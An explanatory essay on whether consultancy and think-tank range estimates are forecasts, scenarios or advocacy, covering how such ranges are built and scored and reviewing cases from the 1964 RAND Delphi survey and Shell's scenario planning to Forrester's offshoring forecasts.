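# Range Estimates from Consultancies and Think Tanks: Forecasts or Advocacy?

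## What a range estimate claims and how it can be scored

A range estimate gives a low and a high figure for a quantity that nobody can yet measure. Consultancies, analyst firms and think tanks publish range estimates of how many jobs new technologies will remove, how much money they will save and when they will reach the market. In a well-known example from November 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that automation could displace 400 million to 800 million workers worldwide by 2030.

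Readers can take that range as a forecast, a scenario or advocacy. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and a count of displaced workers in 2030 could show it to be wrong. A scenario describes what would happen if firms automated at certain assumed speeds, without claiming that they will. Advocacy serves to move readers towards a purchase, an investment or a policy, whether or not its writers intended that.

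The wording rarely shows which reading is right. In a later briefing, the McKinsey Global Institute wrote that automation "will displace some workers" and, in the next sentence, that about 400 million "could be displaced". Trade journalists were less careful. Robotics 24/7's *Robotic Automation to Supplant 800 Million Jobs Worldwide by 2030* (2017) begins with workers who "may lose their jobs" and within a few lines refers to jobs that "will be automated".

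The readings also overlap. A consultancy can build an honest scenario, a newspaper can print it as a forecast, and a minister can quote it to support a training budget. It is therefore more useful to apply three tests to each range than to sort ranges into kinds. The construction test covers how the publisher arrived at the low and high figures, and the outcome test covers how those figures compare with what happened. The use test covers who quoted them and for what purpose, and advocacy shows mostly there. A publisher who attaches a probability to a range and a way of checking it has made a forecast, even if the paper's title contains the word "scenarios".

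Publishers differ in who pays them. Consultancies such as McKinsey earn fees from companies and governments that want advice, and usually fund their published research from those fees. Analyst firms such as Gartner sell research subscriptions to companies that buy technology, and often to companies that sell it. Think tanks are funded by donations, foundation grants and government contracts. RAND, for example, has worked for the US government since the 1940s. Any of these arrangements can give a publisher a reason to prefer a striking number, though that alone does not make the number wrong.

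### How publishers build a range

Publishers calculate most ranges by multiplying three estimates: the scope (how many jobs, tasks or dollars the technology could affect), the adoption rate (what share of firms or consumers will have adopted it by a given date) and the benefit or loss per case. They get the low figure by using low assumptions for all three, and the high figure by using high ones.

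The same chain is well documented in a university study, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025). The paper uses a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which AI's effect on productivity depends on the share of economic activity that AI touches and on the cost savings there. It adds an adoption timeline modelled on the spread of the commercial web and cloud computing. The paper estimates that generative AI could automate work that earns 40 percent of current labour income, almost twice Acemoglu's estimate. It then assumes that the exposed share of GDP equals the exposed share of labour income, and reduces the figure to exclude automation that would not be both feasible and profitable. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula with their own reading of the evidence on each input. Because such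 studies share a formula, most of the disagreement between them has to come from the inputs.

When a publisher produces a range by multiplying uncertain inputs, the chance of reaching either end depends on whether the inputs are independent. Suppose there are three inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. The published range runs from 1 (1 × 1 × 1) to 8 (2 × 2 × 2). If the inputs are independent, each end has a one in eight chance. If the inputs are always all high or all low, the product can only be 1 or 8, and each has a chance of one half.

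| Product | Chance if the inputs are independent | Chance if they move together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The average result is about 3.4 if the inputs are independent and 4.5 if they move together. The midpoint of the range, 4.5, is therefore too high as a best guess in the independent case, where the product exceeds it only one time in eight. Inputs can also offset each other. Firms that adopt a technology early may be those that gain most from it, so that wider adoption brings a smaller average benefit. If this effect is strong enough, neither end of the range can occur. The same three inputs can therefore give a range of 1 to 8 in which the chance of each end is anywhere from zero to one half, depending on how the inputs are related.

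The scope, speed of adoption and benefit can all turn out high or all turn out low. A cheap and capable technology increases all three, and a recession or a hostile regulator can hold them all back.

Risk analysts met this problem decades ago, when they multiplied cautious assumptions about, for example, how much polluted water people drink and how toxic it is. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen 1994) showed that if an analyst sets each of several independent inputs at a high percentile and multiplies them, the product lies at a higher percentile still. Suppose three such inputs are equally uncertain, their logarithms follow the bell curve, and each is set at its 90th percentile. The true product then has only about a 1.3% chance of exceeding the calculated one. Similarly, multiplying the low ends of three 80% ranges together, and then the high ends, gives a range of about 97%. *Measures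 of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen 1994) examined five published simulations as well as the simple formulas and found that the effect was dramatic in some cases and slight in others, so no rule of thumb can correct for it.

*Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997), from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), sets conditions for EPA's own risk simulations, which draw many random sets of inputs. Analysts must discuss moderate to strong correlations between inputs, account for them, and report how they affect the spread of results. They must also document their methods well enough for an outsider to reproduce the results. A publisher of technology ranges could meet the same conditions by adding a page of notes.

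### Calibration, resolution criteria and the interval score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the true value eight times in ten is well calibrated. Only a record of many ranges can show this, since even a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges miss one time in five.

People's ranges contain the true value less often than they expect. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, recall a classic study in which students gave ranges they were supposedly 98% sure of, but 42% of the ranges missed the true value. Business managers' 90% ranges for quantities in their own industries contained the true value in 38% to 58% of cases. When Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for 95% ranges on general-knowledge questions, 43% of the ranges contained the answer. The median participant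 would have had to make every range 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Widening an estimate of 200 to 260 million for the US population by that factor would put its lower end below zero.

So overconfidence about each input makes a multiplied range too narrow, while compounding makes it too wide. Readers cannot tell from the two published figures alone which error is larger.

Checking a range against events also requires resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for which data will determine whether the estimate was right. For displaced workers, the criteria would have to specify whether someone who changes tasks within the same firm counts, how to separate automation from a recession, and whose statistics to use. Without them, a defender and a critic can both look at the labour market of 2030 and claim to have been right. Scenarios can have resolution criteria too, if the publisher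 specifies how to recognise that the assumed conditions have occurred. If firms then adopt automation at the assumed speed but the job losses don't follow, the scenario was wrong about the link between adoption and job losses.

Once the outcome is known, the interval score gives a range a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that preceded their 2007 journal article, wrote it as a reward with a minus sign. Turned round, so that lower is better, it reads:

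score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

Here 1 − α is the stated coverage, the probability that the range will contain the outcome. For an 80% range, α is 0.2 and the multiplier 2/α is ten. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) gives the same weight for economic forecasts at that coverage. If the outcome falls inside the range, the score is just the width of the range.

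If one range is 4 to 11 and another is 2 to 3, an outcome of 2.5 gives the wide range a score of 22 (its width of 7 plus ten times its miss of 1.5) and the narrow range a score of 1. An outcome of 5 gives the wide range a score of 7 and the narrow range a score of 21 (its width of 1 plus ten times its miss of 2). At 50% coverage, where α is 0.5, the multiplier falls from ten to four, so the wide range's score for an outcome of 2.5 falls from 22 to 13.

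| Range | 80% coverage, outcome 2.5 | 80% coverage, outcome 5 | 50% coverage, outcome 2.5 | 50% coverage, outcome 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 11 | 22 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 9 |

A range with no stated probability therefore has no definite score when it misses. If a critic computes a score of 22 for "4 to 11", the publisher can reply that the range was only meant to have even odds of containing the outcome. The critic can't work out the intended coverage from the width either. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, reports that software developers estimating task times gave equally wide ranges whether they were asked for 50%, 75% or 90% confidence.

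The multiplier 2/α gives forecasters an incentive to report their ranges honestly. Suppose a forecaster with an 80% range considers raising the upper end by one unit. The extra width always adds one point to the penalty, but it removes ten if the outcome lies above the new end. Raising the end therefore lowers the expected penalty only if the forecaster sees more than a 10% chance of an outcome above it. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best range to publish leaves a 10% chance on each side, which is what an honest 80% range means. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

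Coverage and average width alone can mislead. Gneiting and Raftery simulated 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods for making 95% ranges, and all three methods' ranges contained the outcome about 95% of the time. One method had the narrowest ranges, averaging 3.79 wide against 4.00 for the standard method, but it had a worse score, 10.64 against 9.55. Its ranges shrank to a point when the outcome was hardest to predict.

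Working forecasters use the score routinely. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) describes a version for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected pandemic predictions. This version uses eleven ranges per forecast, with coverages from 10% to 98%. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) applies the score to AI forecasting systems at 50%, 80% and 90% coverage. The score is in the units of the quantity forecast, so a score in millions of jobs cannot meaningfully be added to one in trillions of dollars, and comparison makes sense only between forecasters who answered the same question.

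### Being right and being informative

A forecaster can nearly always be right by being vague. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) described this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, and tested what readers want. In one experiment, participants saw two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The researchers told them that the true number was 159 and asked which estimate was better. Ninety percent chose 140–150, even though it did not contain the true number.

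The interval score gives them some support. At 80% coverage the narrow estimate scores better, with 100 (a width of 10, plus ten times a miss of 9) against 250 for the wide one. At 95% coverage the narrow estimate scores 370, so the wide one, still at 250, is better. The order flips at 92.5% coverage, and nobody had told the participants the coverage of either estimate.

The timing of rewards also matters to publishers. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can judge how informative an estimate is as soon as they hear it, but can't reward its accuracy until the outcome is known. If the range is for a date ten or fifteen years away, the people who wrote it may have retired by then. This delay may give publishers a reason to issue narrow ranges, but publishers of technology estimates often issue wide ones. Wide ranges may appeal to them because, as Teigen found, people judge every outcome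 inside a range as correctly predicted, even one exactly on the boundary, regardless of the forecaster's stated confidence.

Readers also give some parts of a range more weight than others. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, Johnson and Slovic told members of the American public that a chemical in drinking water would most likely give cancer to one person in a million, but that the true figure could be as low as zero or as high as ten in a million. About half thought the highest figure was the correct one. The study used a convenience sample and an imaginary chemical, but newspapers that put 800 million in the headline and 400 million only in the text rely on much the same habit.

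The words around the number add to the effect. Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013), in *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, showed 50 people charts of how long laptop batteries lasted, how much weight dieters lost and how far jeans shrank. Most results lay in the middle. Asked to complete a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last … hours", about three quarters chose the highest value on the chart, and most added "up to". Yet students in a separate test took "possible" to mean a chance of about 53%. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found the same mismatch with "can", which speakers use for extreme and unlikely values but listeners take to mean that the outcome is probable. Someone who writes "up to 800 million workers could lose their jobs" may therefore mean only that the figure is at the edge of what is possible, while readers take it as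 something close to a forecast.

### Exposure, adoption and outcome

Many ranges about jobs begin from an exposure estimate, the share of jobs or tasks that a technology (or a foreign worker) could do. Adoption is the share for which employers use the technology. The outcome, in jobs, pay or output, depends on what employers and workers then do. If 40% of tasks are exposed, employers adopt the technology for half of those, and a fifth of the adopted uses fully replace a worker's time, workers lose 4% of tasks, so a headline that treats the 40% as losses overstates them tenfold.

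Exposure has no single definition. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) counts a task as exposed if a current AI system could at least halve the time needed to do it at equal quality. Analysts choose how much weight to give tasks that need extra software or the ability to process images, because no data determine that weight. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) instead defines exposure as the share of a task's content that current AI could perform. If an AI assistant halves the time a task takes but can't complete any part of it unaided, the task would count heavily under the first definition and hardly at all under the second.

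*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) cites measurements by Massenkoff and McCrory showing that people in several occupations use AI far less than their theoretical exposure would suggest. Records of use are also weak evidence of displacement. As *Who Uses AI?* (2026) explains, conversation logs from an AI platform over-represent the occupations whose members like to use that platform. Even when corrected for this, the logs do not show how much of a worker's time AI has taken over, or whether employers want more or fewer workers once a task becomes cheaper.

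Jobs that were already changing may attract AI, which makes it hard to tell whether adoption caused an outcome. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, groups workers by broad occupation and country and compares AI adoption in each group with the tasks that workers said they had lost or gained. To separate AI's effect from changes already under way, it uses only the part of adoption predicted by an occupation's exposure combined with how widely the country had taken up AI. The study measures task changes as workers report them, and a worker who loses some tasks may keep the job.

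Each quantity needs its own resolution criteria. A timed trial can show whether AI halves the time for a task, and a survey of employers can show whether they use it. Employment data can't confirm or refute either figure.

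## Think-tank forecasts and scenario planning, 1964–2000

In the 1960s, American think tanks began publishing dates by which they expected particular inventions. Some of the same people wrote scenarios to help officials think through wars and crises whose timing nobody could predict. In the 1970s the two practices separated. Forecasters kept collecting dates from experts, while planners at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell decided that prediction was the wrong aim and tried instead to change what their managers were prepared for.

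### The RAND survey

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes a RAND survey of experts about the next fifty years. RAND approached about 150 people and heard from 82, of whom 42 worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons.

The experts answered four questionnaires, about two months apart, without ever meeting. Between rounds, the researchers told them what the group had said and asked dissenters for their reasons. This procedure is known as the Delphi technique. For scientific breakthroughs, each expert spread probabilities over several periods, and the researchers worked out the year by which that expert gave the breakthrough a 50% chance of happening. The published range covered the middle half of those years. For reliable weather forecasts, the first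 estimates had a median of 1975 and a range of 1972 to 1988.

Such a range shows how much experts disagreed, not how unsure each of them was. If every expert had given even odds by 1975, the range would have shrunk to that single year, although each would still have seen a 50% chance of a later date. Gordon and Helmer also asked some panels for the year by which they were 90% confident. That year was typically 1.8 times as far away, so an invention with even odds of arriving within 20 years had a 90% chance of arriving within 36. The charts of predicted inventions left out the 90% dates.

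Feedback between rounds typically narrowed the ranges to about five eighths of their original width, but closer agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The median date for wide social acceptance of personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, partly because the researchers reworded the question. Wording also affected the forecast for a machine that could comprehend an IQ test and score above 150. The range narrowed from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000 after the researchers explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions.

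The weapons panel gave dates under two alternative assumptions, unchanged policy and a government crash programme, and then a single date with no assumption. Precision, measured by the narrowness of the range, was typically 30% lower for these unconditional dates than for dates that assumed unchanged policy, because the experts had to guess what the government would do. A publisher who offers only scenarios leaves that guess to the reader.

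Gordon and Helmer did not claim that the predictions were reliable, and they defined forecasting as mapping possible futures. But they combined the panels' medians into portraits of 1984 and 2000, written in the future tense. In these portraits, people would have a permanent base on the Moon by 1984 and would have landed on Mars by 2000. World population would be 4.3 billion in 1984 and 5.1 billion in 2000. The true figures were about 4.8 billion and 6.1 billion.

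The automation panel also produced an early estimate of job losses. Its chart places the automation of office work, "leading to displacement of 25% of current work force", between items dated 1974 and 1979. A third of the panel expected social upheaval, and most of the others thought that measures such as retraining would prevent it. Total US employment grew by about half between 1964 and 1984. This does not fully settle whether the forecast was wrong, because the item did not specify whether displaced workers who found other jobs would count.

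Gordon and Helmer drew warnings from answers like these and called for "far-sighted" measures to reorganise society around automation. They knew that publication might influence events, and that an expert who expected this could become a "would-be manipulator of the future". *Prospects of Technological Progress* (Helmer, 1967) was mainly about the part forecasts play in shaping society. The 1964 survey was a forecast with some advocacy added, and Gordon and Helmer acknowledged this more openly than many later publishers did.

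RAND's own review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), credits the panels with correctly predicting artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation. It applies no scoring rule and mostly ignores the predicted dates. The 1964 report predicted that translating machines would help worldwide communication by 1984, well before most people had access to one.

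### *The Year 2000*

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist formerly at RAND, co-founded another think tank, the Hudson Institute, in 1961. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. The book also contained scenarios they called surprise-free projections, which extended current trends and assumed no great crisis. They warned that such a projection could be the most probable of a thousand possible futures and still have less than a 1% chance of occurring.

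Kahn and Wiener explained what they meant by a range in a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. If they wrote that something should lie between five and ten, they would bet on it at two to one, five to one or twenty to one, "as the case may be". Those odds imply coverage of 67%, 83% or 95%, and therefore an interval-score penalty of 6, 12 or 42 points for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range.

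### Shell's case against prediction

Pierre Wack worked for Shell's French subsidiary and knew Kahn's scenarios. His team tried the method on two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open its oil market. Combining them gave four scenarios, which proved of little help to decision-makers. Wack later led the planning group that extended the method to the whole company.

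Wack (1985) begins his argument in *Scenarios* by observing that forecasts are often right. Most assume that tomorrow will resemble today, and in quiet years it does, so managers learn to rely on them. The forecasts then fail at turning points, when a company's whole strategy may be out of date. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts for US economic growth in 1982 was 2.1%, but the economy shrank by 1.8%. In 1978, a large oil company published a range for world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it.

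Wack did not think better forecasters could solve this, because too many forces were at work. He proposed separating what had already been decided from what was still open. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows about it can predict that a flood will reach the towns downstream within days. He wanted planners to find the equivalents in their own business, explain the forces behind them, and use scenarios for the rest. The scenarios succeeded if they changed how managers saw the world, whichever one came closest to events. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) defended forecasts on similar grounds, arguing that an inaccurate forecast can still be useful if it helps planners tell genuine uncertainty from the kind they could avoid.

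The best defence of publishing several futures without probabilities is that managers can agree on what to do even if they disagree about how likely each future is. Shell's practice shows how this could work. In 1973 its planners expected a sharp disruption in oil supply, but many managers were still planning for growth. The planners therefore added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, and asked how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. Suppose that preparing costs 1 and being caught unprepared costs 10. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a disruption is above 10%, so managers who disagree about whether it is 30% or 70% can still agree to prepare. They have to agree that it is above 10%, however, so the method still needs rough probabilities.

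Shell's planners used probabilities themselves. One of their 1972 scenarios assumed that oil would remain plentiful, which required finding the necessary reserves in every oil region. Shell's exploration staff put the chance at 30% in each region, so the chance of success in even three independent regions would be under 3%. Wack called this the "three-miracles" scenario because it also required producing countries to pump oil against their own interests and the world to manage without spare capacity. Countries such as Saudi Arabia had a reason to leave oil in the ground because they were going to earn more than they could usefully spend.

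By 1973 the Shell group was certain that oil prices would rise rapidly during the decade, and unsure only when, by how much and how people would react. This forecast came true when the oil embargo began that October, although its 1972 scenarios had put the disruption in 1975. The most famous success of Shell's method therefore owes a good deal to a correct prediction, even though Harvard Business Review (2013) later wrote that the method "has never really been about predicting the future".

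Wack's defence also excludes scenarios that merely put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel in 1995. He dismissed these as "first-generation" work that did not help decision makers. The same objection could be made to a report that gives a low and a high figure for job losses with little explanation of what would produce either.

The evidence that scenarios improve decisions is thin, and much of the Shell story comes from Wack himself. By his account, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. The magazine strategy+business reports that most companies that write scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them. Scenarios can also serve a company's image. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of the climate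 scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. Most of the companies gave few details of how they had built their scenarios, and the assumptions varied so much that a company could pick a future that suited it.

### How the dated predictions scored

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) checked the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener had forecast. Eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds independently rated each one on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45% of the innovations had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as a success.

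About 80% of the predictions in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. The highest ratings went to predictions such as cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and the lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright attributes the difference to a trend that forecasters could already see and extend in 1967, as computing and communications equipment became steadily cheaper and more capable.

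The judges differed widely in how many predictions they thought had come true. They agreed most on predictions with a clear meaning, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Muehlhauser, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, accepted Albright's scores and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. They had written that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". If they meant that 90 to 95 of the innovations would arrive by 2000, a result of 45 shows extreme overconfidence. If they meant only that 90 to 95 of them each had a good chance, perhaps 65% to 90%, they should still have expected at least 58 successes. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book gave odds of up to five to one in favour of innovations on a second, "less likely" list, so anything on the main list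 should have had a chance above 83%. He also points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items, so it is hard to know whether 45% was a poor result for the time.

A count of successes also doesn't measure how fast things changed. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that someone extending past trends from 1966 would have expected far more change than occurred in materials, transport and medicine, and too little in electronics. This fits Albright's 80%, since a prediction that comes true earlier than expected still counts as correct. Kay adds that automated grocery shops were technically feasible but people did not want them. Kahn and Wiener's list, like many later exposure estimates, was more informative about what engineers could build than about what customers would adopt.

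Later studies of other forecasts reported very different success rates. Fye and colleagues (2013) compared the year each forecast gave for an event with the year the event happened. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, in their study, 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking further did. A forecast succeeded if its error was no more than 30% of its horizon, so one made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. Longer-range forecasts were less accurate even though this rule allowed them larger errors.

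Kott and Perconti's own study found much higher accuracy. They collected 81 statements about military technology in 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements they felt qualified to judge. A technology counted as available if any country had a fully tested system, a company offered it for sale, or someone was using it even experimentally. The scientists could give partial credit, and where they disagreed, the final score gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76. Statements about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Albright found a gap in the same direction.

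| Study | Horizon | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | Average rating of 2 or lower from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | Event close to the predicted year, early or late | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The same | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20 to 29 years | Technology available somewhere by the deadline, with partial credit | 76% |

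Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from the scoring rules. If a forecaster in 1995 expected a weapon in 2020 and it appeared in 2003, Kott and Perconti would count a success, but Fye and colleagues would count a failure because the weapon came nine years before the window opened. Kott and Perconti also dropped statements that were too vague to judge, and required only that a technology exist, whether or not armies had adopted it in any numbers. They removed the original authors' caveats, turning "it is possible, if" into "will", so we cannot tell from their result whether those authors were well calibrated. They also did not count important technologies that none of the five sources mentioned.

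Kott and Perconti's own interests may matter here too. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director, and they concluded that such forecasts can support decisions on long-term research funding, which their laboratory depended on. Their most generous measure counted a statement as correct if it pointed to a direction that researchers were still pursuing with some success, and 89% of statements met it. Under a stricter measure that counts only statements scoring above 0.5, 59 out of 81, or 73%, were correct.

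The choice of judge can matter even more. Supporters of the futurist Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy, a figure that includes predictions "off by a year or two". Luu, a software engineer, checked the list one supporter cited and put its accuracy at 7%.

### Mobile phones and the internet's electricity

In the early 1980s, McKinsey reportedly forecast for AT&T that about 900,000 mobile phones would be in use by 2000. The United States passed that number in 1987 and had about 109 million subscribers by the end of 2000. The forecast is one of the best-known failures of the period, but also one of the hardest to check.

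Most versions can be traced to an October 1999 article in *The Economist*. The article reported that McKinsey's consultants had noted the heavy handsets, weak batteries, patchy coverage and high prices, and that AT&T left the market because of their estimate. It gave 900,000 phones as the figure for the whole world, but many later versions apply that figure to the United States alone. The article did not identify the study by title or date, and no published copy is known, so nobody can tell whether 900,000 was a central estimate, the low end of a range or the answer to a narrower question.

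The story also leaves out the break-up of AT&T. Under a settlement with the US government, its local telephone companies became independent in 1984 and took the mobile licences with them. A bad forecast was therefore not the only reason AT&T had to buy its way back into the mobile business in 1994, when it acquired McCaw Cellular. People who want to argue that cautious forecasts are the dangerous ones like to repeat the anecdote, which may help explain why so few of them have looked for the study.

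The second case is much better documented. In May 1999 the energy analyst Mark Mills published *The Internet Begins with Coal*, which estimated that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity. In *Forbes* magazine that month, Mills and Peter Huber wrote that the digital economy could be using half of the country's electricity within a decade. The report was published by the Greening Earth Society, a group set up by the Western Fuels Association, a cooperative that supplied coal to power stations. Rising demand for electricity was good for the society's backers and gave them a useful argument against limits on carbon emissions. In February 2000 Mills testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives at a hearing entitled "Kyoto and the Internet".

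Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, checked the calculation line by line. Mills had multiplied the number of devices by the power each one used, and many of his power figures were far too high. The *Forbes* article assumed that a typical computer and its accessories used 1,000 watts, but a desktop computer and monitor of the time used less than 200. With corrected inputs, Koomey's team estimated that the internet used about 1% of US electricity, an eighth of Mills's figure. A fuller study from the same laboratory found that all office and network equipment used about 2% of US electricity, or 3% including telephone equipment and the manufacture of electronics.

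The laboratory also had an interest, since it advised the government on saving energy. But anyone with a power meter could check its wattage figures, and the coal industry's backing would not have mattered if Mills's figures had been right. Mills's forecast was wrong too. Koomey later estimated that data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010.

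## Estimates of jobs lost to offshoring since 2002

Estimates of jobs lost to offshoring were the next technology estimates to cause a national argument in the United States, after those of the internet's electricity use. No government agency could count these jobs reliably. A company offshores a service when it replaces work done at home with work done abroad, either by a supplier or by its own foreign office. By 2002, cheap data links and a large supply of English-speaking graduates in countries such as India had made this practical for call centres, bookkeeping and programming.

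Forrester, an analyst firm, forecast how many US jobs would move abroad. The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) estimated what offshoring was worth to the United States and what share of service jobs people could do from abroad. Alan Blinder, a Princeton economist and former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, estimated how many US jobs could move abroad but not how many would.

### Forrester's 3.3 million

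In November 2002, the Forrester analyst John McCarthy projected that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015. GAO's *International Trade* (2004), a review by the US Congress's audit agency, describes the method. Forrester ranked each occupation on four factors. For each rank, it assumed that a growing share of jobs would have left by 2005, 2010 and 2015, and applied those shares to the number of jobs in 2000. Forrester set the weights by its own judgement. The calculation left out growth in the workforce and any jobs that offshoring might create elsewhere in the economy.

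The result was a single figure with no range or probability. Forrester treated it as a forecast, writing in a notice to journalists that it had "predicted" the move (Forrester, 2004). Readers had to combine estimates from several publishers to get a range. Goldman Sachs thought offshoring could affect up to six million US jobs over a decade. Ashok Bardhan and Cynthia Kroll, at the University of California, Berkeley, counted 14 million jobs in "at-risk" occupations and called that the outer limit.

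In May 2004 Forrester raised its estimate of jobs lost to offshoring by the end of 2005 by about 40%, from 588,000 to 830,000, but raised its estimate for 2015 only from 3.3 to 3.4 million. *Offshoring (a.k.a. Offshore Outsourcing) and Job Insecurity Among U.S. Workers* (Levine, 2005), a Congressional Research Service report, gives the totals for the years in between, from which the yearly additions can be calculated.

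| End of year | Total jobs moved | Added per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 315,000 | – |
| 2004 | 540,000 | 225,000 |
| 2005 | 830,000 | 290,000 |
| 2006 | 960,000 | 130,000 |
| 2007 | 1,100,000 | 140,000 |
| 2008 | 1,200,000 | 100,000 |
| 2010 | 1,700,000 | 250,000 |
| 2015 | 3,400,000 | 340,000 |

The two revisions had different causes. Forrester attributed the near-term increase to faster adoption. Companies that had tried small projects were expanding them, Indian suppliers were offering more kinds of service, and IBM and Accenture planned to add almost 9,000 jobs in India. The 2015 figure rose only because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) had updated the job counts it was based on. Forrester had redrawn its adoption curves but seems to have kept their end points the same. It first projected that 2.7 million jobs would leave in the ten years after 2005, and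 its update lowered that to 2.6 million.

The table shows an odd pattern in which departures surge for two years, fall by more than half, and then reach their fastest rate in the period that was hardest to predict. The update also lowered the starting point. According to Mahalingam, a journalist in Bangalore, Forrester had first expected about 400,000 jobs to have moved by the end of 2003. The update put the number at 315,000, so Forrester announced an acceleration just after its earlier forecast had proved too high.

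### Unions, legislators and offshoring advisers

Opponents of offshoring were the first to cite the number. Members of Congress and labour activists called it a cause for great alarm, according to HeraldNet's *Flight of jobs abroad on rise*. Senator John Kerry cited Forrester's findings when he introduced a bill in 2003 to regulate call centres, according to *Study supports controversial offshore numbers* (Frauenheim, 2004). By January 2004, legislators in several states had proposed banning or restricting state contracts with firms that used offshore workers, and unions were lobbying Congress for similar federal laws. *It's tough to track jobs leaving the U.S* (Geewax, 2004) described these campaigns and noted that the available estimates rested largely on "hunches and extrapolations".

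Supporters of free trade used the same forecast to argue that the losses were small. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, calculated that 3.4 million jobs by 2015 came to about 257,000 a year, which it called a few drops in a big bucket. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that the losses in any available forecast were a small fraction of a workforce of 138 million. They had a point, since US employers cut about eight million jobs every quarter in 2002 and created nearly as many. But a national total doesn't measure the effect on programmers or call-centre staff, among whom Forrester expected the losses to be concentrated.

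Forrester's paying readers, who included companies deciding whether to offshore, had a different use for the forecast. Forrester's *Offshore Vendors Provide Better Value For The Money* reported that 88% of the offshore users in one of its surveys rated foreign suppliers above American ones on value. When Forrester projected that 1.2 million European jobs would move by 2015, it warned that "laggards" who failed to offshore would lose competitiveness, and that this would matter more than the lost jobs. An executive could use such a projection to judge how fast rivals were moving, even if a union saw it as a reason for a new law. GAO noted that, of the seven private-sector estimates it reviewed, all except the Berkeley study came from firms that sold consulting services to companies.

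The forecast may also have encouraged the offshoring it predicted. When Forrester launched its 2004 update, its analysts said press coverage was a large cause of managers' growing interest in offshoring. Miller (2004), in *Offshoring is taking off, Forrester reports*, recorded the remark and added that even hostile articles about cheap foreign labour seemed to tempt executives. This is only the analysts' impression, and 58% of the 139 companies in Forrester's survey that year still neither offshored work nor planned to.

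The numbers changed as people passed them on. BusinessWeek (2004) called Forrester's average of 300,000 jobs a year "probably conservative," then cited 14 million white-collar jobs whose work could move. Forrester's forecast looks low next to that figure, which counts every job that could move rather than those expected to. In a 2005 report, Levine told Congress that "almost five million" jobs might move by 2008. That is roughly the sum of Forrester's totals for 2003 to 2008, but those totals are cumulative, so adding them counts the same jobs more than once. Forrester's total for 2008 was 1.2 million.

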